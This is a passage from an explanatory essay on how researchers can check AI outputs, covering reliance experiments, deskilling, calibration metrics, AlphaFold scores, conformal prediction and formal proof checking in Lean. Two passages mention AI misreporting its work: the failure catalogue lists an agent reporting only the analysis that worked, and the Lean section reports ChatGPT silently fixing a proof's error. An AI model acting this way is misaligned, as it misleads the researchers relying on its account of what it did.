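The figures for Vicente and Matute compare the ten pictures on which the AI was wrong with ten equally difficult ones on which it was right. The warning made people much less likely to accept wrong advice but hardly changed how often they accepted right advice, so it helped them tell the two apart.

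The other result in the table is less encouraging. In *To Err Is AI! Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. They gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer with the most influential words highlighted, and then made a final decision. They did this for two sets of ten reviews. Between the sets, most participants did an exercise on eight other reviews, in which they corrected the highlights, said whether the AI was right, and received feedback. The table counts only reviews on which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's.

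After the exercise, participants took less good advice and slightly more bad advice. Their accuracy fell from 67% to 63%, although they could have scored 80% by always following the AI. One likely cause is that the AI was wrong on half of the exercise's reviews but only a fifth of the others, which made it look worse than it was. Of the overall changes, only the fall in accuracy was statistically significant. The changes also did not differ significantly between conditions, so tiredness may account for some of the decline.

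More specific information can lead users to rely more on a tool where it is accurate. Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, told some participants which types of case the AI was bad at, such as telling two species of woodpecker apart. These participants were better at telling one pair of woodpeckers apart than people who saw only the AI's answer. In a hotel review task, participants who received warnings did no better on the cases the warnings covered. They were still more accurate overall than people without AI, mainly because they followed the AI more on the other cases.

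A trainer can derive such descriptions from data. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) uses an algorithm to search for groups of similar cases on which either people or the AI do better, and a language model to describe each group. In one task, the AI looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs. It was right 78% of the time overall but only 62% of the time when there were one to four lights. In each lesson, a user tries an example, learns whether the AI was right, and then sees how people and the AI perform on similar cases.

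General demonstrations of a model's limits have achieved less. After registering their hypotheses, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 members of the British public an AI system's predictions about 15 skin lesions. Everyone saw the same explanation of each prediction, including a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it. Some participants first saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions. One group also saw that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction even though the lesion was the same.

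The examples alone made no significant difference to how well people's trust matched the AI's accuracy. The demonstration of limits affected ratings of individual predictions inconsistently and did not affect answers to a general questionnaire on trust. Calibration did not improve with practice. The particular set of cases that participants saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their case-by-case trust was calibrated, while the introduction explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues measured ratings, so their results do not show whether anyone would have rejected more wrong predictions.

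One simple explanation fits most of these experiments: warnings and training make people check more, but checking improves discrimination only if they can recognise the right answer. Students could count cells, and Cabrera's participants could tell the woodpeckers apart without help, but few people can spot a fake hotel review or a melanoma. The experiments also differ in many other ways, so a proper test would give the same warning to skilled and unskilled users of the same tool.

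### Losing the skill to check

If checking depends on skill, a tool that erodes its users' skill also makes its own errors harder to catch. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI in the three months after.

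Critics replied that the doctors also became much busier. The study covers 795 examinations before the change and nearly 1,400 after it, about half of them with AI, so tiredness or haste might explain the decline. It also did not include centres that had not adopted AI for comparison. The results with AI give the critics some support, because the detection rate was 25.3%, no better than the unaided rate before the change. A change in patients or workload would lower the detection rate both with and without AI, but so would a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for.

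A loss of six points in three months would be alarming if AI caused it. The study justifies measuring doctors' unaided performance regularly, but it doesn't establish how much skill they lose.

People can also learn to repeat a tool's mistakes. After the first part of Vicente and Matute's experiment, the students continued without the AI. Those who had received no information misclassified 19% of the type of picture that the AI had always got wrong, but only 3% of equally difficult pictures of the opposite type. This suggests that some of them had learned the AI's bias.

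Trainees may be at greater risk because they could come to depend on a tool before they learn the skill. *Upskilling or deskilling?* (2025) notes that most quantitative studies of AI support in radiology have involved experienced radiologists, so there is little evidence for or against this.

### A failure catalogue for language models

A research group could draw up an FMEA for the language model it uses. The entries might include:

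- *Invented references.* The authors and title look plausible, but the paper does not exist or the details are wrong.
- *Plausible wrong code.* The program runs without an error message but, for example, silently drops every patient with a missing value.
- *Reused ideas.* The model presents as new an idea that someone has already published. Only 38% of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined came with any account of how their makers checked for novelty.
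- *Selected results.* An agent tries many analyses and reports the one that worked, or compares its method with a weak alternative.
- *False consensus.* A summary of the literature smooths over a real disagreement.

Scoring the entries could correct a group's priorities. Suppose the group gives invented references 8 for occurrence, 4 for severity and 2 for difficulty of detection, since anyone can look up a paper. The product is 64. Wrong exclusions in code might be rarer and score 3, 8 and 9, for a product of 216. They would then deserve more attention than invented references, which are better known, even though few people look for them.

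The scores would soon be out of date, because a language model's typical errors can change whenever the company behind it updates it. A ring on a CT image, by contrast, has had the same cause for decades. An old catalogue can waste time and also do harm. For example, if a new version stops inventing references, users who have learned to look for invented ones may take a clean reference list as a sign that the rest of the work is sound. Each entry therefore needs a date, a model version and a test that the group can rerun.

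As failures become rarer, users also get less practice at spotting them. If 1% of outputs contain a certain error, someone who carefully checks 50 outputs has a 61% chance of never seeing it. A group can compensate by planting errors in training examples, as the spacecraft experiments did, but it should tell users how common the errors are in real use. Otherwise users may conclude that the tool is worse than it is, as He's participants did.

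Users also have fewer visible signs of error than a radiographer, who can recognize a streak because it crosses bones and organs as no anatomy does. A false sentence has the same grammar and tone as a true one. Gogovi (2026), in *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research*, points out that invented content often suits the field and fits the rest of the text, so detecting it may take expert knowledge. Fluent, assured language might also worsen automation bias, but *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested this directly.

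Experience with human colleagues may be a poor guide too. Radiologists overlook or misclassify abnormalities but rarely report ones that do not exist, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions* (2026). Someone used to checking a colleague's report for omissions might not think to check whether a reported finding exists. The paper proposes teaching radiology trainees to recognise invented findings, and ACR's *ai powered learning for smarter radiology education* proposes using AI errors as teaching cases, but neither idea has been tested.

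### A course for researchers

In spring 2026, Gogovi taught a 13-week course at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania on using AI for literature reviews. Students worked with five AI tools and compared their reliability, because lessons about a single product would soon be obsolete. They had to be able to explain and defend every claim they submitted, whatever part AI had played in writing it.

The course teaches students to match their checking to the task. When a general language model writes references from memory, students check every one, because earlier studies found error rates of 30–50% in bibliographic details. When a tool extracts facts from a paper it has access to, Gogovi considers checking a 25% sample enough for most purposes. A sample that size will detect frequent errors but can miss rare ones. If two of 40 extracted facts are wrong, a random check of ten will miss both 56% of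 the time.

In surveys before and after the course, students' confidence that they could detect invented content rose by 1.45 standard deviations, a very large increase. But a student who becomes more confident without becoming more accurate may check less. A direct test of accuracy would give students a literature review with planted errors and compare their results with those of similar students who had not taken the course. It would need to count both the errors students caught and the correct statements they rejected.

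## Confidence scores attached to single results

A user who knows how a tool fails still has to judge whether a particular result is one of those failures. Quality control only shows whether the tool is working in general, so many tools attach a measure of confidence to each result.

### Error bars, flags and withheld results

Some instruments can calculate an error bar from theory. Radioactive decays occur at random, so a count of 400 has a standard deviation of about √400 = 20, or 5%. For a count of 10,000, this falls to 1%. But the error bar covers only the error that the theory describes. If the detector misses a tenth of all decays, the error bar will barely change, but the result will be about 10% too low.

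Laboratory analysers also check whether a result is fit to report. If a sample contains more glucose than the reportable range covers, the software flags it, and staff dilute the sample and measure it again. Rough handling can burst red blood cells, and the potassium they release can make a healthy patient look dangerously ill. The analyser estimates the damage from the colour of the sample. The laboratory can set it to withhold the potassium result when the damage exceeds a chosen limit, so the doctor does not have to decide how far to trust a misleading number.

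These warnings are based on known physics and chemistry. An AI model's confidence score usually comes from training, as its answers do, so someone has to test the score too.

### Expected calibration error

To test whether a model's confidence is calibrated, researchers sort answers with known outcomes into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
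|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 75 | 15 points |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 0 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* is the total. For the table, the ECE is ½ × 15 + ½ × 0 = 7.5 points, or 0.075.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 100 at 60%, and 75 answers in each group are right. With a separate bin for each group, the model is 15 points overconfident in one and 15 points underconfident in the other, so the ECE is 15 points. With all 200 answers in one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, and the ECE is zero.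 Small samples, on the other hand, inflate the ECE. In a bin of 20 answers, a perfectly calibrated model with 80% confidence will show an average gap of about 7 points between confidence and accuracy by chance.

A tool can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for a subgroup of questions. Suppose half of the 60% answers in the table are about chemistry, with 45 of 50 right, and half are about geology, with 15 of 50 right. Together they match the 60% score, but a geologist who relies on it will be wrong more than twice as often as right.

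### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Calibrated scores do not help a user find errors if every answer has the same score. Researchers measure discrimination, or how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones, with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

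For the answers in the table, the AUROC is only 0.59. Relabelling every 90% as 75% would reduce the ECE to zero but leave the AUROC at 0.59, because the answers would stay in the same order. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that, in practice, a standard correction also left the order of the answers unchanged in all 22 combinations of model and task. Correcting the scores helps a user who needs to know whether an answer is at least 80% likely to be right, but it does not make the errors easier to find.

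The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and the score depends on both calibration and discrimination. The answers in the table score 0.225. Giving every answer a confidence of 67.5%, the overall accuracy, would score 0.219, and changing only the 90% labels to 75% would score 0.214. The model's overconfidence therefore raises its score by more than its weak discrimination lowers it.

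### AlphaFold's two measures of confidence

The fullest scientific test of confidence scores comes from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, and AlphaFold gives each residue a score called pLDDT, from 0 to 100. This predicts how the structure around the residue would score in a standard comparison with the real structure, based on how many distances between nearby atoms are correct within set tolerances. A pLDDT of 90 is therefore a predicted score of 90 on that comparison rather than a 90% chance that the structure is right.

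The predicted aligned error covers how distant parts of a protein are positioned relative to each other. For each pair of residues, it estimates how far one would be from its true position if someone lined up the predicted and real structures on the other. It is measured in ångströms (Å), and a typical bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long. If a protein has two rigid halves joined by a flexible link, every residue in both halves may have a high pLDDT even though the angle between the halves is wrong. A large predicted aligned error between the halves would be a sign to the user that the angle may be wrong.

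DeepMind found that pLDDT was as likely to be too high as too low, and that it had a correlation of 0.76 with the score it predicts. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) ran an independent check against X-ray crystal structures. For scale, they also compared pairs of crystal structures in which the same protein was packed differently.

| Residues compared | Median difference | Share off by more than 2 Å |
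|---|---|---|
| pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| pLDDT 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| pLDDT 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two crystals of the same protein | 0.3 Å | 5% |

pLDDT ranks residues well by accuracy, but even some of the highest-scoring residues have large errors. If ten residues with a pLDDT above 90 line a pocket where a drug might bind, and their errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one is off by more than 2 Å. In practice errors tend to cluster, so any one pocket is less likely to contain an error, but a pocket with one error may have several.

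pLDDT does not cover some of the error. Many predictions were accurate locally but slightly distorted overall. Distances between atoms 4 to 8 Å apart were typically off by 0.1 Å, while those between atoms about 50 Å apart were off by 0.7 Å.

Side chains, the parts of residues that stick out from the protein's backbone, also had errors that bending does not explain. Terwilliger and colleagues attached the predicted side chains to the published backbones of 102 proteins, then compared the resulting models with electron density maps they had calculated without using the published structures. Among side chains with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% differed substantially from the published structure, and 7% clearly conflicted with the X-ray data. For pairs of crystals, the figures were 6% and 2%. The conflict rate was also 7% among the residues of most interest to biologists, the 733 that the original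 papers had mentioned by name.

These proteins were relatively easy to predict. In the sample, 86% of residues had a pLDDT above 90, compared with 36% across all human proteins, so the error rates for the lower bands are based on fewer residues.

Newer tests show that a score that is good for one use can be poor for another. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) examined how well AlphaFold 3 predicts the way a mutation deforms a protein. Restricting the analysis to structures with a pLDDT of at least 90 did not improve the match between predicted and real deformations. A biologist can therefore have good reason to trust a predicted structure without having any reason to trust the small difference between two predictions.

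### Turning a score into a probability

Many biologists want to know how two proteins bind. For this, AlphaFold condenses the predicted aligned errors between the proteins into a score called ipTM. Each pair of residues contributes 1/(1 + (error/*d*₀)²), where *d*₀ is a distance that depends on the length of the protein. If *d*₀ is 5 Å, an expected error of 2 Å contributes 0.86 and one of 10 Å contributes 0.20. The software averages these values for each residue and takes the highest average. The result is between 0 and 1, so users easily mistake it for a probability.

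Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, tested ipTM, AlphaFold's confidence score for interfaces, on 1,922 complexes with known structures. The score was good at separating high-quality predictions from the rest (AUROC 0.88), but it was poorly calibrated as a probability of high quality, with an average gap of 0.44 between the score and the observed frequency (expected calibration error). No single score could be calibrated for every purpose, because biologists use three quality standards (acceptable, medium and high) and a prediction generally has a different probability of meeting each.

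The researchers corrected this with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. They used complexes with known structures to learn what share of predictions at each ipTM met a given standard. For the high-quality standard, the ECE fell to 0.01 on complexes not used in the fitting, while the AUROC hardly changed.

But the correction worked less well on 304 complexes from another collection, where the corrected score's ECE was higher than the raw score's for two of the three standards (for medium quality, for example, it was 0.16 instead of 0.09). About 30 complexes from the new collection were enough to fit a better curve. The probabilities, like the accuracy of a radiology model, need local testing, but a fairly small test may be enough.

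### How structural biologists use the scores

Crystallographers often use AlphaFold's predictions as a starting point. An X-ray experiment records only part of the information needed to work out a structure, and a good initial model can supply the rest. *An outlook on structural biology after AlphaFold* describes software that trims a prediction, splits it into separate domains and fits them to the data. According to *AlphaFold two years on*, the two main software packages also convert pLDDT into an estimated B-factor, the usual measure of how blurred an atom's position is, so that later steps can give less weight to the doubtful parts of the prediction.

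The scores set how much weight each part of the prediction gets at the start, and the X-ray data can still override them. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating predictions as hypotheses and determining important details by experiment. The accuracy a biologist needs depends on the question. An error of 1.1 Å matters little in a comparison of distantly related proteins that differ by 2 or 3 Å, but it may mislead someone fitting a drug into a pocket.

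### Language models' stated confidence

Users of a language model usually have to rely on the confidence expressed in its answer, because many companies do not provide the underlying probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. They say overconfidence is common because training a model to follow instructions and please its users tends to harm its calibration. Most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who train for high scores reward guessing.

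Results for recent models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Guessing among the four options with 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.19, and five models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.10, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Gemini was right more often, so Claude's confidence must have been more informative for their scores to be equal.

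The averages again hid differences between types of question. The worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was severely overconfident about physical puzzles and the exact wording of books, but slightly underconfident on questions whose answers nobody could look up, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day.

Results were much worse on harder problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, with a probability for each. The researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87.

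| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 of the 87 problems, but it solved nine. Its expected calibration error was 0.51, and its Brier score of 0.35 was worse than the 0.25 that anyone could get by answering 50% every time. Still, the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had given at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could reasonably use the scores to decide which problems to try first, but not to estimate how many the model would solve.

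Two features of the study limit how far its results apply to stated confidence in general. The model chose the problems, and any list of problems that look solvable will include many that are harder than they look, so selection probably explains some of the overconfidence. The probabilities were also forecasts made before the work began, whereas a scientist usually wants to know whether a finished answer is right. The AUROC of 0.71 is also imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.1, because there were only nine successes.

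A model can contain better information about whether its answer is right than its stated confidence conveys. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity carries a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, but that this signal is almost unrelated to the confidence stated in the text. The researchers reduced the calibration error considerably by reading the signal and adjusting the output to match. Most scientists cannot do this with a commercial model, because it requires access to the model's internals.

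### Agreement between repeated answers

A user can also ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If eight of ten answers give the same melting point, the user might take 80% as the confidence score. Longer answers rarely match word for word, so the user or another program has to group them by meaning.

Asking a model the same question several times and checking how often the answers agree measures precision, not accuracy. A badly calibrated analyser can give the same wrong potassium result ten times, and a model that has learned a common misconception can repeat it just as consistently. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement rules out only errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Ten answers also cost about ten times as much as one. As with any other score, the user has to compare the agreement with known outcomes before treating it as a probability.

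### Prediction sets

A model can also return a set of possible answers with a guarantee that the set will contain the right one in, say, 90% of cases. The usual method is conformal prediction. Suppose a laboratory has a model that identifies bacteria from images and gives a probability for each species:

1. Staff run the model on 99 samples whose species they know, and note the probability that it gave to the true species each time.
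2. They sort the 99 probabilities and take the tenth lowest, say 15%, as the threshold.
3. For a new sample, the software lists every species with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives three species 70%, 20% and 6%, the list contains the first two.

The guarantee follows from counting. If the new sample is like the others, the probability the model assigns to its true species is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The list misses the true species only if that probability is among the ten lowest, which happens at most 10% of the time. This works even if the model's confidence isn't calibrated, but a poor model needs long lists to meet the guarantee, which *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) describes as valid but useless in practice.

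The argument depends on one assumption, exchangeability, which means that the new sample could just as well have been any of the 99. If the laboratory buys a new microscope or starts to receive samples from another region, the assumption fails and the 90% no longer holds. A new version of the model also invalidates the 90% until staff repeat the procedure.

Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over samples. If 95% of samples come from a common group, the lists could contain the true species for 94% of that group and only 14% of the rest. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) also find it unclear how such a guarantee relates to the decision maker's goals. A doctor with a list of two species, only one of which needs urgent treatment, may still want to know how likely each is.

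Nobody can list every possible free-form answer in advance, so most methods collect a number of answers from the model and keep some of them as the set. *MiRD* (2026) notes that this usually assumes at least one of the collected answers is acceptable. If the model produces no acceptable answer to 15% of questions within the allowed number of attempts, no selection from those attempts can include an acceptable answer for 90% of questions. *MiRD* therefore limits the chance of this failure separately from the chance of discarding an acceptable answer.

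### Do users act on the scores?

A score can help only if it changes what people do, and that depends on what the score measures. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues had 30 programmers correct faulty code from OpenAI's Codex, a 2022 model. A language model produces code in small pieces called tokens, each with a probability. In one condition, the software highlighted the tokens with the lowest probabilities. In another, it highlighted tokens that most programmers in a separate group had changed when correcting the same code.

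Highlighting low-probability tokens made almost no difference to how often programmers changed them. They left 74% of the highlighted tokens unchanged, compared with 77% of the same tokens when nothing was highlighted. The likely reason is that a low probability often marks a free choice, such as the name of a new variable, rather than a mistake. Several obvious errors were not highlighted. One programmer ignored the highlights because there were so many that they became "noise".

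Highlights based on other programmers' edits worked better. Programmers left 35% of the highlighted tokens unchanged, compared with 54% of the same tokens without highlighting, and finished about a minute sooner than with the probability highlights. They also passed more of the tests, but that difference could be due to chance. The method is only a demonstration, because people had to correct the same code beforehand. It might also encourage over-reliance. In one task, deleting the single highlighted character made the code pass every test but left a rare case wrong, and three of the nine programmers who saw that highlight submitted the flawed version. The error was about as common without it, so the experiment can't show whether the highlight caused the mistake.

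Evidence on displayed probabilities is weak too. In an experiment with visual puzzles, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people who saw the AI's probabilities recovered from 38% of its errors, compared with 16% for people who saw explanations written by a language model. The differences between the displays were not statistically significant, and no display clearly improved accuracy over showing the AI's answer alone.

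Prediction sets have done better in at least one trial. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, found that people randomly assigned conformal sets were more accurate than those assigned fixed-size sets with the same coverage. Conformal sets are longer when the model is less certain, so unlike fixed-size sets, their length shows how uncertain the model is.

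Measuring reliance on a set of answers is harder than measuring reliance on a single answer. If a doctor first suspects pneumonia, sees a list with pneumonia and heart failure, and keeps the original diagnosis, it is unclear whether the doctor followed the advice. *A Framework for Measuring Appropriate Reliance on Set-Valued AI Advice* (Mishra and Schoeffer, 2026) proposes measures for people who answer once, see the advice and then answer again. For a choice between categories, the framework measures correct reliance on the AI and on oneself separately. For numbers, it separates how much someone used the advice from whether the advice brought them closer to the truth. If someone estimates 50, sees an interval of 60 to 80 and changes the estimate to 65 when the true value is 55, they relied on the advice and their error doubled from 5 to 10.

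Another approach is to replace the user's judgement about trust with a rule, as the analyser does when it withholds a potassium result. The system in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* requires experts to choose an answer from its prediction set, so they never have to decide when to overrule it. But an expert who knows the right answer cannot give it when the set leaves it out, so with 90% coverage even a perfect expert could be wrong in one case in ten.

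## Checking results by an independent route

A confidence score comes from the same tool as the answer, so whatever spoiled the answer may have spoiled the score too. Hospital and laboratory staff who doubt a reading can look for confirmation elsewhere. They have four common ways of doing this, none of which requires them to open the instrument:

- *A repeat.* If a blood potassium result is alarmingly high, measuring the same tube again can catch a blocked pipette, but not red blood cells that burst while a nurse was drawing the blood. A fresh sample can catch both.
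- *A second method.* Laboratories screen urine for drugs with antibodies, which sometimes also bind to ordinary medicines. They confirm a positive result with mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by mass.
- *A second reader.* In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third reader or a panel settles disagreements.
- *A test of a prediction.* If a lump on a scan is a fluid-filled cyst, a doctor should be able to draw fluid from it with a needle.

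A check is more useful when it shares less with the original reading. Two measurements of one tube share the blood, the analyser and its calibration, while the two drug tests share little more than the urine. A radiologist reads an image less independently after learning a colleague's opinion.

### When two checks miss the same errors

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both checks miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of errors. More generally, if each check misses a share *p* and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*:

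share missed by both = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If two checks each miss 10% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, both checks miss 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 3.7% of errors, nearly four times the 1% they would miss if they were independent. An error missed by one check has a 37% chance of being missed by the other, instead of 10%.

Adding a mediocre but independent check can therefore catch more errors than adding a better one that is correlated with the first. If the first check misses 10% of errors and an independent second check misses 30%, together they miss 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%, compared with 3.7% for the two better but correlated checks.

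Checks developed separately can still fail together, because some errors are hard for everyone to avoid or notice. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

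A research group can estimate the correlation by planting errors and counting how many both checks miss, but it needs to plant a lot of them. Among 100 planted errors, the two checks in the example would both miss about one if they were independent and about four if they were correlated, a difference that is hard to distinguish from chance. Among 1,000, the figures would be 10 and 37.

### What it costs to check different outputs

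AI models produce many kinds of research output, and some are much easier to check than others. The table lists them roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Output | A good check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Run a proof checker | Whether the formal statement says what the mathematician meant |
| Code with tests | Run the tests | Cases that the tests leave out |
| Data analysis | Repeat it with separately written code | Whether the data and method suit the question |
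| Claim about the literature | Read the cited passage | Relevant papers that the model did not cite |
| Hypothesis about nature | Do an experiment | Whether the result holds outside the laboratory |
| Judgement of quality | Ask several experts separately | Whether the experts are right |

The order depends on how many items need checking as well as on the kind of check. Checking one citation takes minutes, but a literature review may have hundreds. Ranking checks by effort is also different from ranking them by the strength of their evidence. Ding and colleagues rank them by strength, with formal verifiers at the top, then executable tests and physical experiments, and with human judgement and the opinions of AI models near the bottom. Experiments are among the strongest checks, but they also take some of the most effort.

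Passing tests may be weak evidence that code is correct if the tests cover few cases. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) reports that when researchers made the tests in a standard coding benchmark more thorough, a substantial share of the solutions that had counted as correct failed. Tests written by the same model as the code are weaker still. If the model misreads "over 65" as including people aged exactly 65, it will probably make the same mistake in the test.

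If separately written programs in R and Python give the same result, they have probably carried out the analysis plan correctly on that dataset. But they will also agree if the plan calls for the wrong statistical test.

Experiments limit how quickly researchers can check hypotheses. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues that AI has made ideas easier to produce but has not done the same for experiments, since cells still need time to grow. One of its examples is a search for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford University, chose two candidates, and the company's Co-Scientist system chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring.

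The experiment is good evidence of how the two drugs affect cells, but weak evidence that Co-Scientist chooses drugs better than Peltz does. If two of five drugs work, a random split into groups of three and two will put both working drugs in the group of three 30% of the time.

Experiments can also depend on the judgement they are meant to check. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, was reported to have made dozens of inorganic compounds. Critics later questioned how it had identified them, and Ding and colleagues conclude from the case that success depends on trustworthy measurement of the product.

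### What a proof checker settles

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A single sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. A referee who checked only the new steps in the latter two manuscripts would have missed the error.

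Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. The three withdrawn manuscripts did not. When someone submits a Lean proof, a core program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules, regardless of how the author found the proof. A mistake by an AI model can make the check fail, but it cannot make a false statement pass, so a mathematician can be sure of a theorem that came from a completely opaque process.

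This depends on the kernel, which is itself a program and has had at least one bug that called its soundness into question. Developers have written separate kernels that recheck the same proofs. A presentation from the Lean project (2026) argues that disagreements between kernels reveal bugs that neither would catch alone. As with a second method in the laboratory, the value of a separate kernel depends on its not sharing the first one's faults.

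People still have to check that the formal statement is the intended one. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so the theorem becomes false if it is written for all natural numbers, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept this version as a well-formed statement but will reject any attempted proof of it. Failed proofs therefore reveal mistakes that make a statement false, but not mistakes that turn it into a different true statement.

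A Lean expert can see the mistake about Fermat at a glance, but some statements are far longer. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard library. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all those definitions carefully, and he considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. However, a definition could still be wrong in a way that looks harmless and leaves the theorem true.

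Readers also need to check which result the code covers. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but anyone who took the presence of Lean code as proof of the main theorem would have been wrong about 13% of the time.

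A written proof may be wrong even when the formal theorem is the right one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to write this proof in Lean, ChatGPT corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid proof. Lean confirmed that the theorem is true, but a student who submitted the original proof would still have been wrong.

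Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper controls the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The Lean version uses *m* + 5, so it proves something weaker. They do not say the paper's lemma is false, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. But a mathematician who uses the paper's sharper estimate in another proof is relying on an argument that the Lean kernel never checked.

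Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve the ambiguities in every mathematical text. A typical paper may still be easy to translate, but a research group that leaves the comparison to software has no guarantee that the result is correct.

Formal checking used to take too much work for most papers. Mitchell Taylor (2026) reports in *Lean for the working mathematician* that mathematicians can now verify their own papers with a subscription to a leading AI model. Checking a large proof can still require a powerful computer. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, and Buzzard could not check it on an ordinary machine, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

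### Auditing a random sample

Most research outputs have no equivalent of a proof checker, and experts may not have time to check them all. They can check a random sample instead and estimate how many errors the rest contain.

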